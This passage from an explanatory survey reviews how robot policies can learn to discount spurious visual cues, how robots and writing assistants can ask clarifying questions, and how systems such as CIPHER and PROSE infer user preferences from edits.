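If a dataset links each task to one viewpoint, the most direct remedy is to add examples that break the link. Xing and colleagues did this for the π0 policy that had learned to choose its task by viewpoint, adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints. Success on swapped combinations of instruction and viewpoint rose from 20% to 75%, and the robot stopped carrying out the wrong task. None of the new demonstrations showed the original two tasks from swapped viewpoints, so the policy had apparently learned something more general about viewpoints.

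When new demonstrations are too expensive, an image generator can redraw the old ones. Redrawing every image from the other viewpoint raised success on swapped combinations to 55%. In another experiment, swapping objects between scenes reduced the robot's reliance on the misleading cue from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. A score of 1 means that the robot always follows the cue.

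Someone still has to know which factor to vary and vary it independently of the task. Otherwise, more variety can do harm, as it did when each task had a different viewpoint.

Too much generated footage can also make a policy worse. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, choose the proportion of synthetic data before training. They extract visual features from each candidate mixture, find the direction in which the features vary most, and calculate:

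signal-to-noise ratio = |average along that direction| / standard deviation along that direction

As the share of synthetic data grows, this ratio can rise and then collapse. Tong and colleagues pick the mixture with the highest ratio before the collapse. Trying every mixture on the robot would be impractical, since training one policy on their 200 recorded episodes took about 50 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report that the approach improved success in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%. But a high ratio only suggests that training will be stable, not that the synthetic data broke the right correlation.

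### Training the policy to discount a cue

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* introduced a method called DILL in September 2026. DILL also uses altered footage, but it specifies which differences the network should ignore. One encoder learns to give a clip the same code before and after a change of viewpoint, background or lighting. A second encoder learns to give the same code to different clips with the same appearance. A further training term keeps the two codes statistically unrelated.

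The robot policy then learns to predict the first code for the next few moments. This code describes how the task should progress, whatever the scene looks like. Training is also designed to keep the appearance code out of the policy's representation of the present.

In a simulated test with swapped viewpoints, the base policy never completed the requested task and scored 0.73 for following the viewpoint. DILL succeeded in 58% of trials and scored 0.05 on the same measure. Ordinary future prediction, which includes appearance, never succeeded. On a real robot, DILL raised success on swapped combinations from 29.7% to 80.2% and eliminated the observed shortcuts. A version that used the code for the present moment did about as well, at 83.3%, so ignoring appearance seems to prevent the shortcuts, rather than predicting the future.

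On the real robot, DILL also did slightly better than the base policy in familiar conditions, with 88.9% success against 84.1%. In simulation, it did worse than the best ordinary policy on unaltered scenes (81.6% against 95.3%), but better when the camera, lighting, background or image noise changed (69.1% against 57.7%). A policy trained on the same altered footage without DILL's objectives had 38.2% success under these changes.

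DILL learns to ignore the kinds of change its designers chose to make. It also handled some they had not included, such as cast shadows and moving backgrounds. But the paper warns that a background that is irrelevant in one task may be part of another, so a policy that always ignores it could lose information it needs.

Gerigk and colleagues take a more adversarial approach in their task scrubbing method (October 2026). During training, a small classifier is trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's updates before they reach the visual part of the policy. The same errors that improve the classifier therefore change the visual features to make the task harder to identify, while the instruction still reliably indicates the task.

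| Cue and model | Success, original pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Followed the wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| Viewpoint, π0 | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| Viewpoint, π0.5 | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| Background, SmolVLA | 98% → 95% | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| Background, π0 | 94% → 85% | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| Background, π0.5 | 97% → 57% | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% |
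| Cup colour and towel (real robot), SmolVLA | 100% → 97.5% | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot), SmolVLA-V1 | 100% → 97.5% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

Each arrow shows the change from ordinary training to training with task scrubbing. The results are strong for most models but weaker for π0.5. With the viewpoint cue, scrubbing worked in two of π0.5's three training runs, and in the third the robot still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. Each real-robot result comes from a single trained policy.

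The cue remains after scrubbing, as new classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. A simpler method, penalising the policy for attending to the image, worked for the SmolVLA models, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of trials.

The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and its strength needs careful tuning. Gerigk and colleagues tuned it partly by checking success on swapped pairings, which is possible only if someone already suspects the cue and can build the test. They also trained on only two tasks at a time. In a larger collection of tasks, the image gives legitimate clues about the task. For example, a scene without a drawer rules out opening one. Scrubbing might make those clues harder to use.

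*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the copycat problem by training the network to predict, from past images, the difference between the next action and the previous one. In the earlier recording of 1,000 frames with 20 switches between braking and driving, this difference is zero in 980 frames. The network can't predict when the other 20 will come from the previous action alone, so it has to use something else, such as a pedestrian's movement.

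A second network chooses the action from these features and the current image. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is not guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action. They also assume that the current image doesn't reveal that action. A visible brake light would break this assumption, and the policy could go back to copying the previous action.

### When the cues never come apart

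Cloned policies face the same limit as the learned rewards in the coffee scene, where two features always changed together. Suppose a bowl stands exactly 20 cm to the left of the cup in every demonstration. "Reach for the cup" and "reach 20 cm to the right of the bowl" then produce identical motions. Dai and colleagues show that, for a linear policy, more demonstrations of the same kind cannot determine which rule is right.

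This limit also applies to task scrubbing. It works on demonstrations in which the instruction and the viewpoint always match, but only because its designers have already decided that the instruction defines the task. If a factory used coloured trays to tell a robot which job to do, the same training could teach the robot to ignore the trays. Scrubbing also wouldn't help with the cup and the bowl, since both are in the image and neither identifies the task. Object dropout would hide each of them at random, so it wouldn't favour the cup over the bowl.

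If the bowl stayed beside the cup in every trial, both rules would earn the same reward, so even running the policies would not distinguish them. Putting a marker on the cup or moving the bowl before some of the demonstrations would point the robot to the right object. Moving the bowl provides the same kind of evidence as a person sliding a laptop out of a robot's way.

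## Asking the person which feature mattered

Adding markers or rearranging objects helps only if someone thinks to do it. A robot that recognises an ambiguity can ask about it instead. In the coffee scene, it could ask "Was that about the table or the laptop?", and a one-word answer would identify which feature the pull was about.

Clarifying queries are questions or requests for data that a system puts to a person to settle what was meant. They take several forms:

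| Query | Example | What the answer may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Name a feature | "Was it the height of the cup?" | How much the feature counts, and in which direction |
| Choose between trajectories | "Which of these two paths do you prefer?" | Why the person prefers it |
| Mark good and bad segments | "Which parts of this path were wrong?" | What was wrong with them |
| Give a new demonstration | "Show me again, thinking about the laptop" | Which details of the motion were deliberate |

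In the room where a lower path always takes the cup further from the laptop, asking the person to choose between two paths can't show which feature they care about, but asking them to name the feature can. Asking them to mark the bad segments of a path might also work, because someone who cares about height would mark the whole high path, while someone who cares about the laptop would mark only the stretch near it.

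People seem to favour questions about features when they are learning. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles, and let them ask whatever they liked. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions on average. Of these, 82% were about features ("Does the way in which I grasp this matter?"), 14% asked for a verdict on an action, and 4% asked for a demonstration. Participants could replay the videos at any time, which may explain why they requested so few demonstrations.

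In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot that asked all three kinds of question. Georgia Tech reported that 72% of participants called the feature questions the smartest, though people found it easiest to judge whether an action was right.

### Measuring a question in bits

A robot can compare questions by their expected information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. Measured in bits, the gain is:

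information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the intended feature)

H is entropy. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew which feature the person meant, so it measures how unreliable the answer is.

A correction might be equally likely to have been about any of four features: closeness to the table, distance from the laptop, tilt, or distance from the person. A reliable answer to "Was it the table?" will be yes a quarter of the time, so it gives an average of −0.25 × log₂0.25 − 0.75 × log₂0.75, or 0.81 bits of information. "Was it the table or the laptop?", meant as a yes/no question, splits the possibilities in half, so a reliable answer gives 1 bit. A reliable answer to "Which feature was it?" gives 2 bits, which is enough to identify the feature.

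The gain falls quickly if people make mistakes. In this table, any wrong answer to the open question is equally likely to be each of the other three features:

| Question | Always right | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was it the table?" | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.09 bits |
| "Was it one of these two?" | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |
| "Which feature was it?" | 2 bits | 1.37 bits | 0.64 bits |

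The open question is the best in every column, but people may not answer every kind of question equally well. If they get the two-feature question wrong 10% of the time, the two-feature question becomes the better choice once they get the open question wrong more than about a third of the time. That could easily happen if the person doesn't know what the robot can measure, or gives an answer like "You were being careless".

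### Comparisons that people can answer

Most research on robots that ask questions has had people choose between trajectories. An early method, volume removal, picks the pair of trajectories expected to eliminate the most candidate sets of weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this method's ideal question shows the person the same trajectory twice. The person has to choose at random, so every set of weights loses half its probability before rescaling. The method counts this as progress even though the answer doesn't favor any set of weights over another.

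In practice, the search usually stops at a question that is less absurd but often still hard, such as whether the person prefers a robot to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain avoids these questions because its second term penalises those the person would find hard to answer.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005), and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

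The researchers also tried a cost that favours pairs of paths differing mainly in one feature, an idea they took from the one-at-a-time work on physical corrections. The cost is a constant, minus the largest feature difference, plus the second largest. The two paths in the coffee scene differ by 2 in both closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, so their cost is just the constant. If a pair differed by 2 in one feature and 0.2 in the next, its cost would be 1.8 lower.

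Asking more questions can also make the robot perform worse if its model lacks a relevant feature. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparison questions. When the robot's model included only two of the three relevant features, its performance fell as it received more answers, because it attributed every choice to one of those two.

### Asking for the reason as well

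A person who picks one of two paths usually knows why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a second question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. They model the answer in the same way as a noisily rational choice:

P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × θ_f × |ΔΦ_f|)

A person is therefore more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two paths. In the coffee scene, the paths differ by 2 for the table, 1 for tilt and 2 for the laptop. With β = 1, someone who only wants the cup low names the table with probability 0.79, and someone who cares only about the laptop does so with probability 0.11. If the robot initially considers these two people equally likely, the answer "the table" raises its probability for the first to 88%. The choice of path would have left the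 odds even, because both people prefer the lower one.

In a small pilot study, people's choices between paths also became more reliable when the robot asked for a reason. The estimated β was 5.65, compared with 1.6 when the robot asked only for comparisons. If two paths' rewards differ by 1, a person with the higher β would choose the better path more than 99% of the time, compared with 83% for the lower β. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be because their method chose easier pairs, since it favoured paths that differed in few features. But participants also felt that naming features helped them compare.

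Ten students then taught a simulated car using 20 queries of each type. In new driving situations, they preferred the car that had learned from reasons 74% of the time. But that car had received up to 40 answers, while the other had received 20, so the study doesn't show that asking for a reason is better than asking for another comparison.

Letting people skip the feature question can help. In simulations with noisy answers, an "I don't know" option raised the probability assigned to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the robot also took likely skips into account when choosing its questions, this probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected a more accurate model of the person to help, and they suspect it interacted badly with volume removal.

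### Marking the bad parts

A path can be good in one place and bad in another, which makes it hard to judge as a whole. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot proposes one path and the person divides it into good and bad segments. Each action in a good segment is evidence for rewards under which that action is best, and each action in a bad segment is evidence against such rewards. The probability that an action is bad is one minus the probability that it is good.

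The robot chooses the path whose critique it expects to change its beliefs most. It weights each possible critique by its likelihood, because it would learn a lot from a surprising one but is unlikely to receive it. It also takes each candidate path from a policy optimal under one plausible reward, so the person sees purposeful behaviour rather than unrelated moves.

In simulated grid worlds, critiquing an eight-step path by dividing it into segments took about two marks on average and produced eight labelled actions. A rival method that asked for the right action at the most uncertain positions learned faster per round, but critiques did better for the same effort, assuming that placing a mark is as much work as demonstrating an action. The critics were computer policies. Random errors in their labels slowed learning, but less so when the robot treated the labels as less reliable.

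### Naming features or showing examples

A robot that asks which feature mattered relies on the person being able to name something it measures. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz tested this in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (2018), with 30 people who taught a robot to sort groceries into four classes. The robot could measure 84 features, including an object's colour and weight and the angles of the robot's own joints.

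Ten people picked useful features from a list, ten crossed out useless ones, and ten chose three example objects from each class. When the robot had only 12 training images, picking features gave significantly better classification than choosing examples or using an automatic selection algorithm. With 100 images, picking features, choosing examples and the algorithm performed about equally well. The researchers had expected examples to work best, since many of the features were technical.

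In a follow-up survey, 48 people chose features for three other tasks. Their choices largely matched the feature sets that earlier researchers had validated for Pac-Man and for navigating through crowds, but not the set for recognising fire in thermal images, which included the skewness of pixel intensities. People can probably name a feature such as "distance from the laptop", but not one that a neural network learned.

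*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) works out how much such answers can help in theory. In the paper's example, a system calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. A person replies that it is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. This feature only has to distinguish the seahorse from the horse, not all fish from all mammals. The system adds "does not live in water" to its horse rule and keeps the rest.

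If the examples fall into m groups, and each pair of groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature, this method makes at most m² mistakes. This is because the system has at most one rule per group, each rule needs at most m conditions, and every mistake adds one condition. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether there are 20 possible features or a million. On a dataset of 101 animals, one run made 14 mistakes.

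The guarantee holds only if the person's answers are right. The algorithm never removes a condition, so one wrong answer could permanently exclude examples that belong under a rule. A robot learning from tired or distracted people would need some way to undo wrong answers.

### Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

The methods so far choose questions without accounting for whether the person neglected something earlier. Merker and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. Because each feature has its own β in their model, the demonstrations reveal only the products β_iθ_i. For example, someone who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 2) but hardly attended to it (β = 0.1) has the same product, 0.2, as someone who cares little about it (θ = 0.2) but attended to it carefully (β = 1), so their demonstrations look alike.

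The method first looks for underspecified features, which matter to the person but about which the data so far contain little information. A feature's total tends to vary less across demonstrations when people attend to it than when they neglect it. How much variance counts as high depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and record the resulting variances.

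The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance for the laptop is five times as likely if the person neglected that feature as if they attended to it, and the variance for distance from people is four times as likely if they attended to that feature as if they neglected it. If all the sets start out equally likely, the robot assigns a 67% probability to the person having neglected only the laptop, 17% to both features, 13% to neither, and 3% to only distance from people.

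Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so the robot needs to rule them out. In the simulations, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. This removed distractors such as distance from an apple or a fork. Reducing eight features to four cuts the number of possible feature sets from 256 to 16. But the prompt told the model to exclude any feature whose relevance was unclear, so the robot might never ask about an unusual preference.

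Once the robot has named the neglected feature, in this case the laptop, and received new demonstrations, it assumes that the original demonstrations have low reliability for the laptop and the new ones have high reliability. For the other features, it assumes the reverse. The robot should not conclude that tilt is unimportant just because someone concentrating on the laptop lets the cup tilt.

In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The exception was closeness to the table. Demonstrators who attended to the other three features often happened to keep the cup low too, so there was little left to improve.

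The variance test could miss ambiguity like that in the coffee scene. If holding the cup at a steady height also keeps its distance from the laptop steady, both features have low variance and the robot flags neither. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated, although their calculation treats the variances as independent. The method seems better suited to finding neglected features than spurious correlates.

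### What the 12-person study showed

Twelve people, most with some experience of robots, guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug. Each person tried three conditions, with two tasks in each, and gave three demonstrations per task. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current best path first, or named a feature that it was unsure about. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in reward on a normalised scale:

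| What the robot did first | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the improvement was only about 2% of the full range. The conditions also favoured the explanations. The robot always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen which one the initial demonstrations neglected. Participants knew all four goals from the start: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. The study therefore tested whether an accurate explanation directs attention, not whether the robot can detect the right feature or whether people know what they want.

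When the researchers removed the special weighting in an ablation, demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the other conditions. The differences between the three conditions were also no longer significant after the researchers applied the weighting to all of them. The gain therefore came mostly from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, rather than from clearly better demonstrations.

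The question was still useful, because naming the laptop gave the robot a reason to believe that the new demonstrations were about the laptop, which it could otherwise only have assumed. Participants' reports support that belief. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, while those who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. Participants' movements also became more variable on features the robot had not named.

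The demonstrations varied more on the named feature too, because people understood the request in two ways. When participants heard that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The request named the feature but didn't specify what to demonstrate about it. Asking "How close to the laptop may I go?" might have worked better.

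Workload scores did not differ significantly between conditions. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which is much like an ordinary correction. A robot could both show its path and name the feature it is unsure about.

### Whether language models ask about the right thing

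A language model can phrase a question without a template, but it first has to notice that a request is ambiguous. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, used 100 recorded dialogues from a Minecraft building game in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" which blocks to place. They gave language models the conversation up to a chosen point and compared the models' responses with what the human builder had done.

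People rarely asked what an ambiguous word referred to. The researchers found only one case where a later clarification question came close to being about such an ambiguity. Builders asked far more often about the task itself, for instance whether a pattern would repeat on the other side. The models asked more about ambiguous references and less about uncertainty in the task. They asked more questions, and more relevant ones, when they were trained to reason or prompted to think step by step.

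One architect said "now the same thing on the other side". The human builder went ahead and later had to make extensive changes. A model given the same conversation asked whether to mirror the blocks, and across which plane. That question targets the ambiguity well, but the models were responding to recorded conversations, so nobody answered them. The experiment therefore could not measure how much work a question would have saved. Only one person judged whether the questions were relevant.

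For corrections, the models' weakness may be the more serious one. A model may notice the ambiguous reference in "Keep it away from that", but a silent pull on a robot arm, or "lower, please", contains no ambiguous reference, and the only uncertainty is why the person wants the change.

People often asked "like this?" after placing some blocks, but none of the tested models did. Acting first and then checking does little harm when the builder can remove the blocks. It would be a poor way to find out whether coffee may be carried over a laptop, because a spill could ruin the laptop.

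### When a best guess is better

Every question takes some of the person's time and attention. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from each question's information gain. They prove that a robot that chooses questions by the resulting score does best to stop asking when no question scores above zero.

In the example with four features, suppose a yes/no question is worth asking only if it gains more than 0.5 bits of information, and people answer wrongly 10% of the time. A first question that splits the features in half gains 0.53 bits, just enough to be worth asking. A second question that splits each of those halves gains the same amount. One feature now has a probability of 81%. The best remaining yes/no question would gain only 0.35 bits, so the robot should stop asking and act on the most likely feature.

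Costs can also determine which kind of question to ask. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad verdicts, and tests it with simulated teachers. Where demonstrations were available, the system typically asked for one first and then switched to comparisons. It asked for more verdicts when the costs were set at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. The system divides information by the logarithm of the cost, so it needs only 1.9 times as much information from a demonstration as from a verdict to choose the demonstration, which costs four times as much. Designers would need to check whether people weigh information against cost in the same way.

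Frequent questions can annoy people even when each one is informative. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared robots that asked a question every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the person invited one. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* summarises the results: constant questions made the interaction undesirable, and questions the person invited suited people better. Cakmak and Thomaz found in earlier work that people may also ignore questions they consider bad. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that a question chosen to be informative for a robot can seem arbitrary or misleading to the person.

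Information gain also leaves out what happens if the robot guesses wrong. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess, and c the loss from asking. A reliable answer is worth having when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. Suppose a question takes five seconds and a wrong guess means another 20-second correction. At 50% confidence, the expected loss from guessing is ten seconds, so the robot should ask, but at 88% the loss is 2.4 seconds, so it should act on its guess. If a wrong guess could ruin the laptop, asking would make sense even at 99%.

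An answer can give the robot information without changing what it does. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the person meant the table, and people answer "Was it the table?" wrongly 10% of the time. Asking gives the robot about 0.12 bits of information on average. But even if the answer is no, the robot should still be 68% sure that the person meant the table. If it acts on its best guess, it will do the same thing after either answer.

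The same applies in the original coffee scene, even if the two explanations are equally likely. The robot should take the low path whether the person meant the table or the laptop, so asking would not improve this trip, though it might improve later ones. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a method that weighs the burden of asking for a skill demonstration against the expected benefit over all the remaining tasks. The robot could also keep both explanations, take the low path for now, and ask when someone moves the laptop onto the table, which is when the explanations first imply different paths.

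## Inferring the preference behind edits and critiques of text

The same ambiguity arises when a person edits a draft. Suppose a writing assistant built on a language model drafts an email to a customer, and the user deletes this paragraph before sending it:

"Please be advised that, pursuant to our recent correspondence, your replacement unit will be delivered on 3 March."

The deletion makes the email shorter and less formal, and it removes a factual claim. The user may want shorter emails, may dislike the stiff tone, or may know that the date is wrong. Deleting another paragraph like this one would leave the same explanations open, but other edits would separate them:

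| Second edit | Length | Formality | Factual claims | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chatty paragraph that contains no facts | Shorter | Higher | Same | Length |
| Rewrites a stiff paragraph casually, at the same length | Same | Lower | Same | Tone |
| Changes "on 3 March" to "in due course" | Same | Same | One fewer | Content |

A writing assistant can compare the original and edited text word by word, whereas a robot has to guess the path a person had in mind from a brief push. A writer can also change a paragraph's tone without changing its length, while a robot arm's joints tend to move together. But nobody can list in advance every feature of a text that a person might care about. The deleted paragraph also contained a passive verb, a legal phrase and a mention of earlier correspondence, any of which could have been the reason for the cut. Recent systems therefore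 have a language model propose the reason in words.

### How CIPHER learns from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework for this problem called PRELUDE. An assistant writes drafts, a user edits them to fit a preference that the assistant cannot observe, and the assistant tries to keep the total amount of editing low. Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged and learns short descriptions of what the user likes. It handles each request as follows:

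1. Convert the request, such as the notes for an email, into a list of numbers that represents its content, and find the most similar past requests.
2. Fetch the description stored with each of those requests, and have the language model merge them into one.
3. Add the merged description to the prompt and write the draft.
4. After the user has edited the draft, count the tokens (words or parts of words) that they inserted, deleted or replaced.
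5. If the user changed almost nothing, store the description just used with the new request. Otherwise, give the language model both versions, ask what preference explains the difference, and store its answer.

After the deletion in the customer email, CIPHER might store "concise, informal" and use it for the next customer. It probably wouldn't store a lesson about the date, because it is prompted for the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". A user who deleted a wrong date is like someone who pushes a robot away from their body when the robot has no feature for distance from people.

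Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated the user, whose preference depended on where a document came from. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points and film reviews as direct questions and answers. The source was hidden from the assistant. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft suited the preference and edited it only if it did not, because without this check it edited even suitable drafts.

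| Method | Edit cost, summaries | Accuracy, summaries | Edit cost, emails | Accuracy, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | | 31,103 | |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | | 32,405 | |
| Similar past edits, with the preference stated first | 40,747 | 23% | 24,292 | 30% |
| CIPHER, similarity measured with MPNET | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
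| CIPHER, similarity measured with BERT | 35,811 | 48% | 8,391 | 36% |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

CIPHER reduced edit cost, the total number of tokens changed, by just under a third for summaries and by up to 73% for emails, though it remained far higher than with the true preference. Using one description for every document produced worse summaries than not learning at all.

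An inferred description counted as accurate if its wording was closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preference for any other kind. Guessing would score 20% for summaries and 25% for emails. A description could pass this test while leaving out much of what the user wanted. Incomplete descriptions were the most common failure. For instance, the language model often missed that the user wanted text addressed to "you".

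The email result is also hard to explain. Only about 26% of the past requests CIPHER retrieved came from the right kind of document, no better than chance, and the CIPHER version with the lowest edit cost also had the lowest accuracy. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found only a weak correlation of −0.43 between PRELUDE's accuracy measure and edit distance. They also point out that four of the five summary preferences asked for brevity in some form, so learning to be brief would often have helped, whatever else the user wanted.

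### Descriptions that users can read

Users can check a written description and correct it. Someone who finds "concise, informal" in the assistant's memory can replace it with "don't promise delivery dates until I confirm them". Descriptions also take fewer tokens to use. On summaries, CIPHER processed less than half as many as the method that put past edits in the prompt.

But a wrong description can sound plausible. Near the end of the summary experiment, CIPHER described the preference for a film review as "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The simulated user wanted concise questions and answers but had no preference for whimsy. The word may have come from news articles. The user wanted those rewritten for young children, and the model often inferred "whimsical" for them.

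The last step of the algorithm can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose CIPHER wrongly infers that the user likes short emails, and the next request is for a one-line reminder. The short draft is fine, so the user leaves it alone and CIPHER stores "short emails" again. Memory now holds two entries for the false preference, although the reminder would have been short under any of the explanations.

PROSE, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, checks its description of a user's preferences against other texts by the same user. It first rewrites the description repeatedly, generating a new text each time and comparing it with what the user wrote. It then splits the description into parts, such as "brief" and "informal", and has a language model score how well each part fits the user's other texts, from −2 to 2. It drops parts with a low average score from memory. For example, if the user's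 other emails were long and casual, PROSE should drop "brief" and keep "informal".

The tests used complete texts written by a simulated user instead of edits. On a scale from 0% for no information about the preference to 100% for the true preference, CIPHER reached about 40% and PROSE about 73%, averaged over four language models. Checking against other texts contributed less than 2 percentage points to PROSE's score. The researchers found that this check removed irrelevant parts of the inferred preferences, but most of those parts had been harmless because they matched what the model would have done anyway.

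Putting the user's past texts directly into the prompt scored about 84%, so the descriptions had lost some information. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, the two approaches scored about the same. Sixteen people who compared the outputs preferred a combination of PROSE and past texts to past texts alone 69% of the time.

### Treating an edit as an answer, a comparison or a cost

A developer can also skip the description and train the language model on the edits. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three ways of doing this:

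| Treatment | What the email edit teaches | When the method works well |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The edited email is the right answer | Users bring drafts close to the ideal text |
| Preference | The edited email is better than the draft | The edits cover the comparisons that matter |
| Cost | The draft needed 18 words of editing | Drafts sometimes come near the ideal, and the cost is easy to predict |

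The theory assumes that people tend to edit worse texts into better ones. If π*(y) is the probability that an ideal assistant would write text y, then for any two texts:

P(user edits y into y′) / P(user edits y′ into y) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

For example, if the ideal assistant would write the short email four times as often as the long one, a user is four times as likely to cut the long email as to expand the short one. The theory also assumes that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft straight into the best possible text. From these assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove that:

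distance from edited texts to ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from drafts to ideal

Distance here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two distributions of texts differ. If the drafts are at a distance of 0.8 and γ is 0.75, the edited texts are at 0.2 or less. If γ is only 0.1, they could still be at 0.72. A model trained to reproduce the edited texts can remain at that distance however many edits it learns from. The preference and cost methods do not have this limit because they do not treat the edited text as ideal, but they may need many more edits.

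None of these methods works out which feature the user meant. Preference training can credit everything that changed, as the all-at-once rule does for a push. If two features, such as length and formality, always change together, as the table and laptop distances did in the coffee scene, the number of edits required for preference training's guarantee can grow without limit.

The experiments reused the PRELUDE tasks, with one language model as the assistant and another as the user. A thorough user edited drafts to fit every part of a preference, while a partial user acted on a random selection of the parts each time. All the tests in this table used the thorough user:

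| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

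The figures are edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. On summaries, supervised training lost nearly all its benefit when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference training was steadier on emails, but it produced worse summaries than no training did when the edits were thorough. The last method tried each trained model on live requests and increasingly used those whose drafts needed less editing. In the four settings, it was never far from the best result but never came first. Misra and colleagues did not test the cost method.

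### What real edits look like

Preferences are easier to infer from simulated users' edits than from people's. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and with 30 people, who edited summaries for children's television or busy managers. Learning from a single edit was enough to improve later drafts for the simulated user, but putting past edits in the prompt gave no significant improvement for people across ten summaries.

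Learning written descriptions did give a significant improvement with people, but that group had only eight people, all of whom appeared to have simply cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou do not trust the result. They also excluded more than half of the 64 people who finished, for rushing or for leaving the first summary unedited. Including those who had not edited it did not change the conclusions.

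Editing for an audience of children, one participant cut a summary of a Google tool to two sentences, leaving out release dates and types of user. From this edit, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences, including active voice, present tense, simpler words, a factual tone and no imagery. A wish for a shorter text could explain most of them, and the original had no imagery to remove. A text that followed the whole list would also have suited the audience badly, because the instructions asked for something exciting and fun. If people mostly delete text, as these participants did, their edits will often be as ambiguous as the deletion in the customer email.

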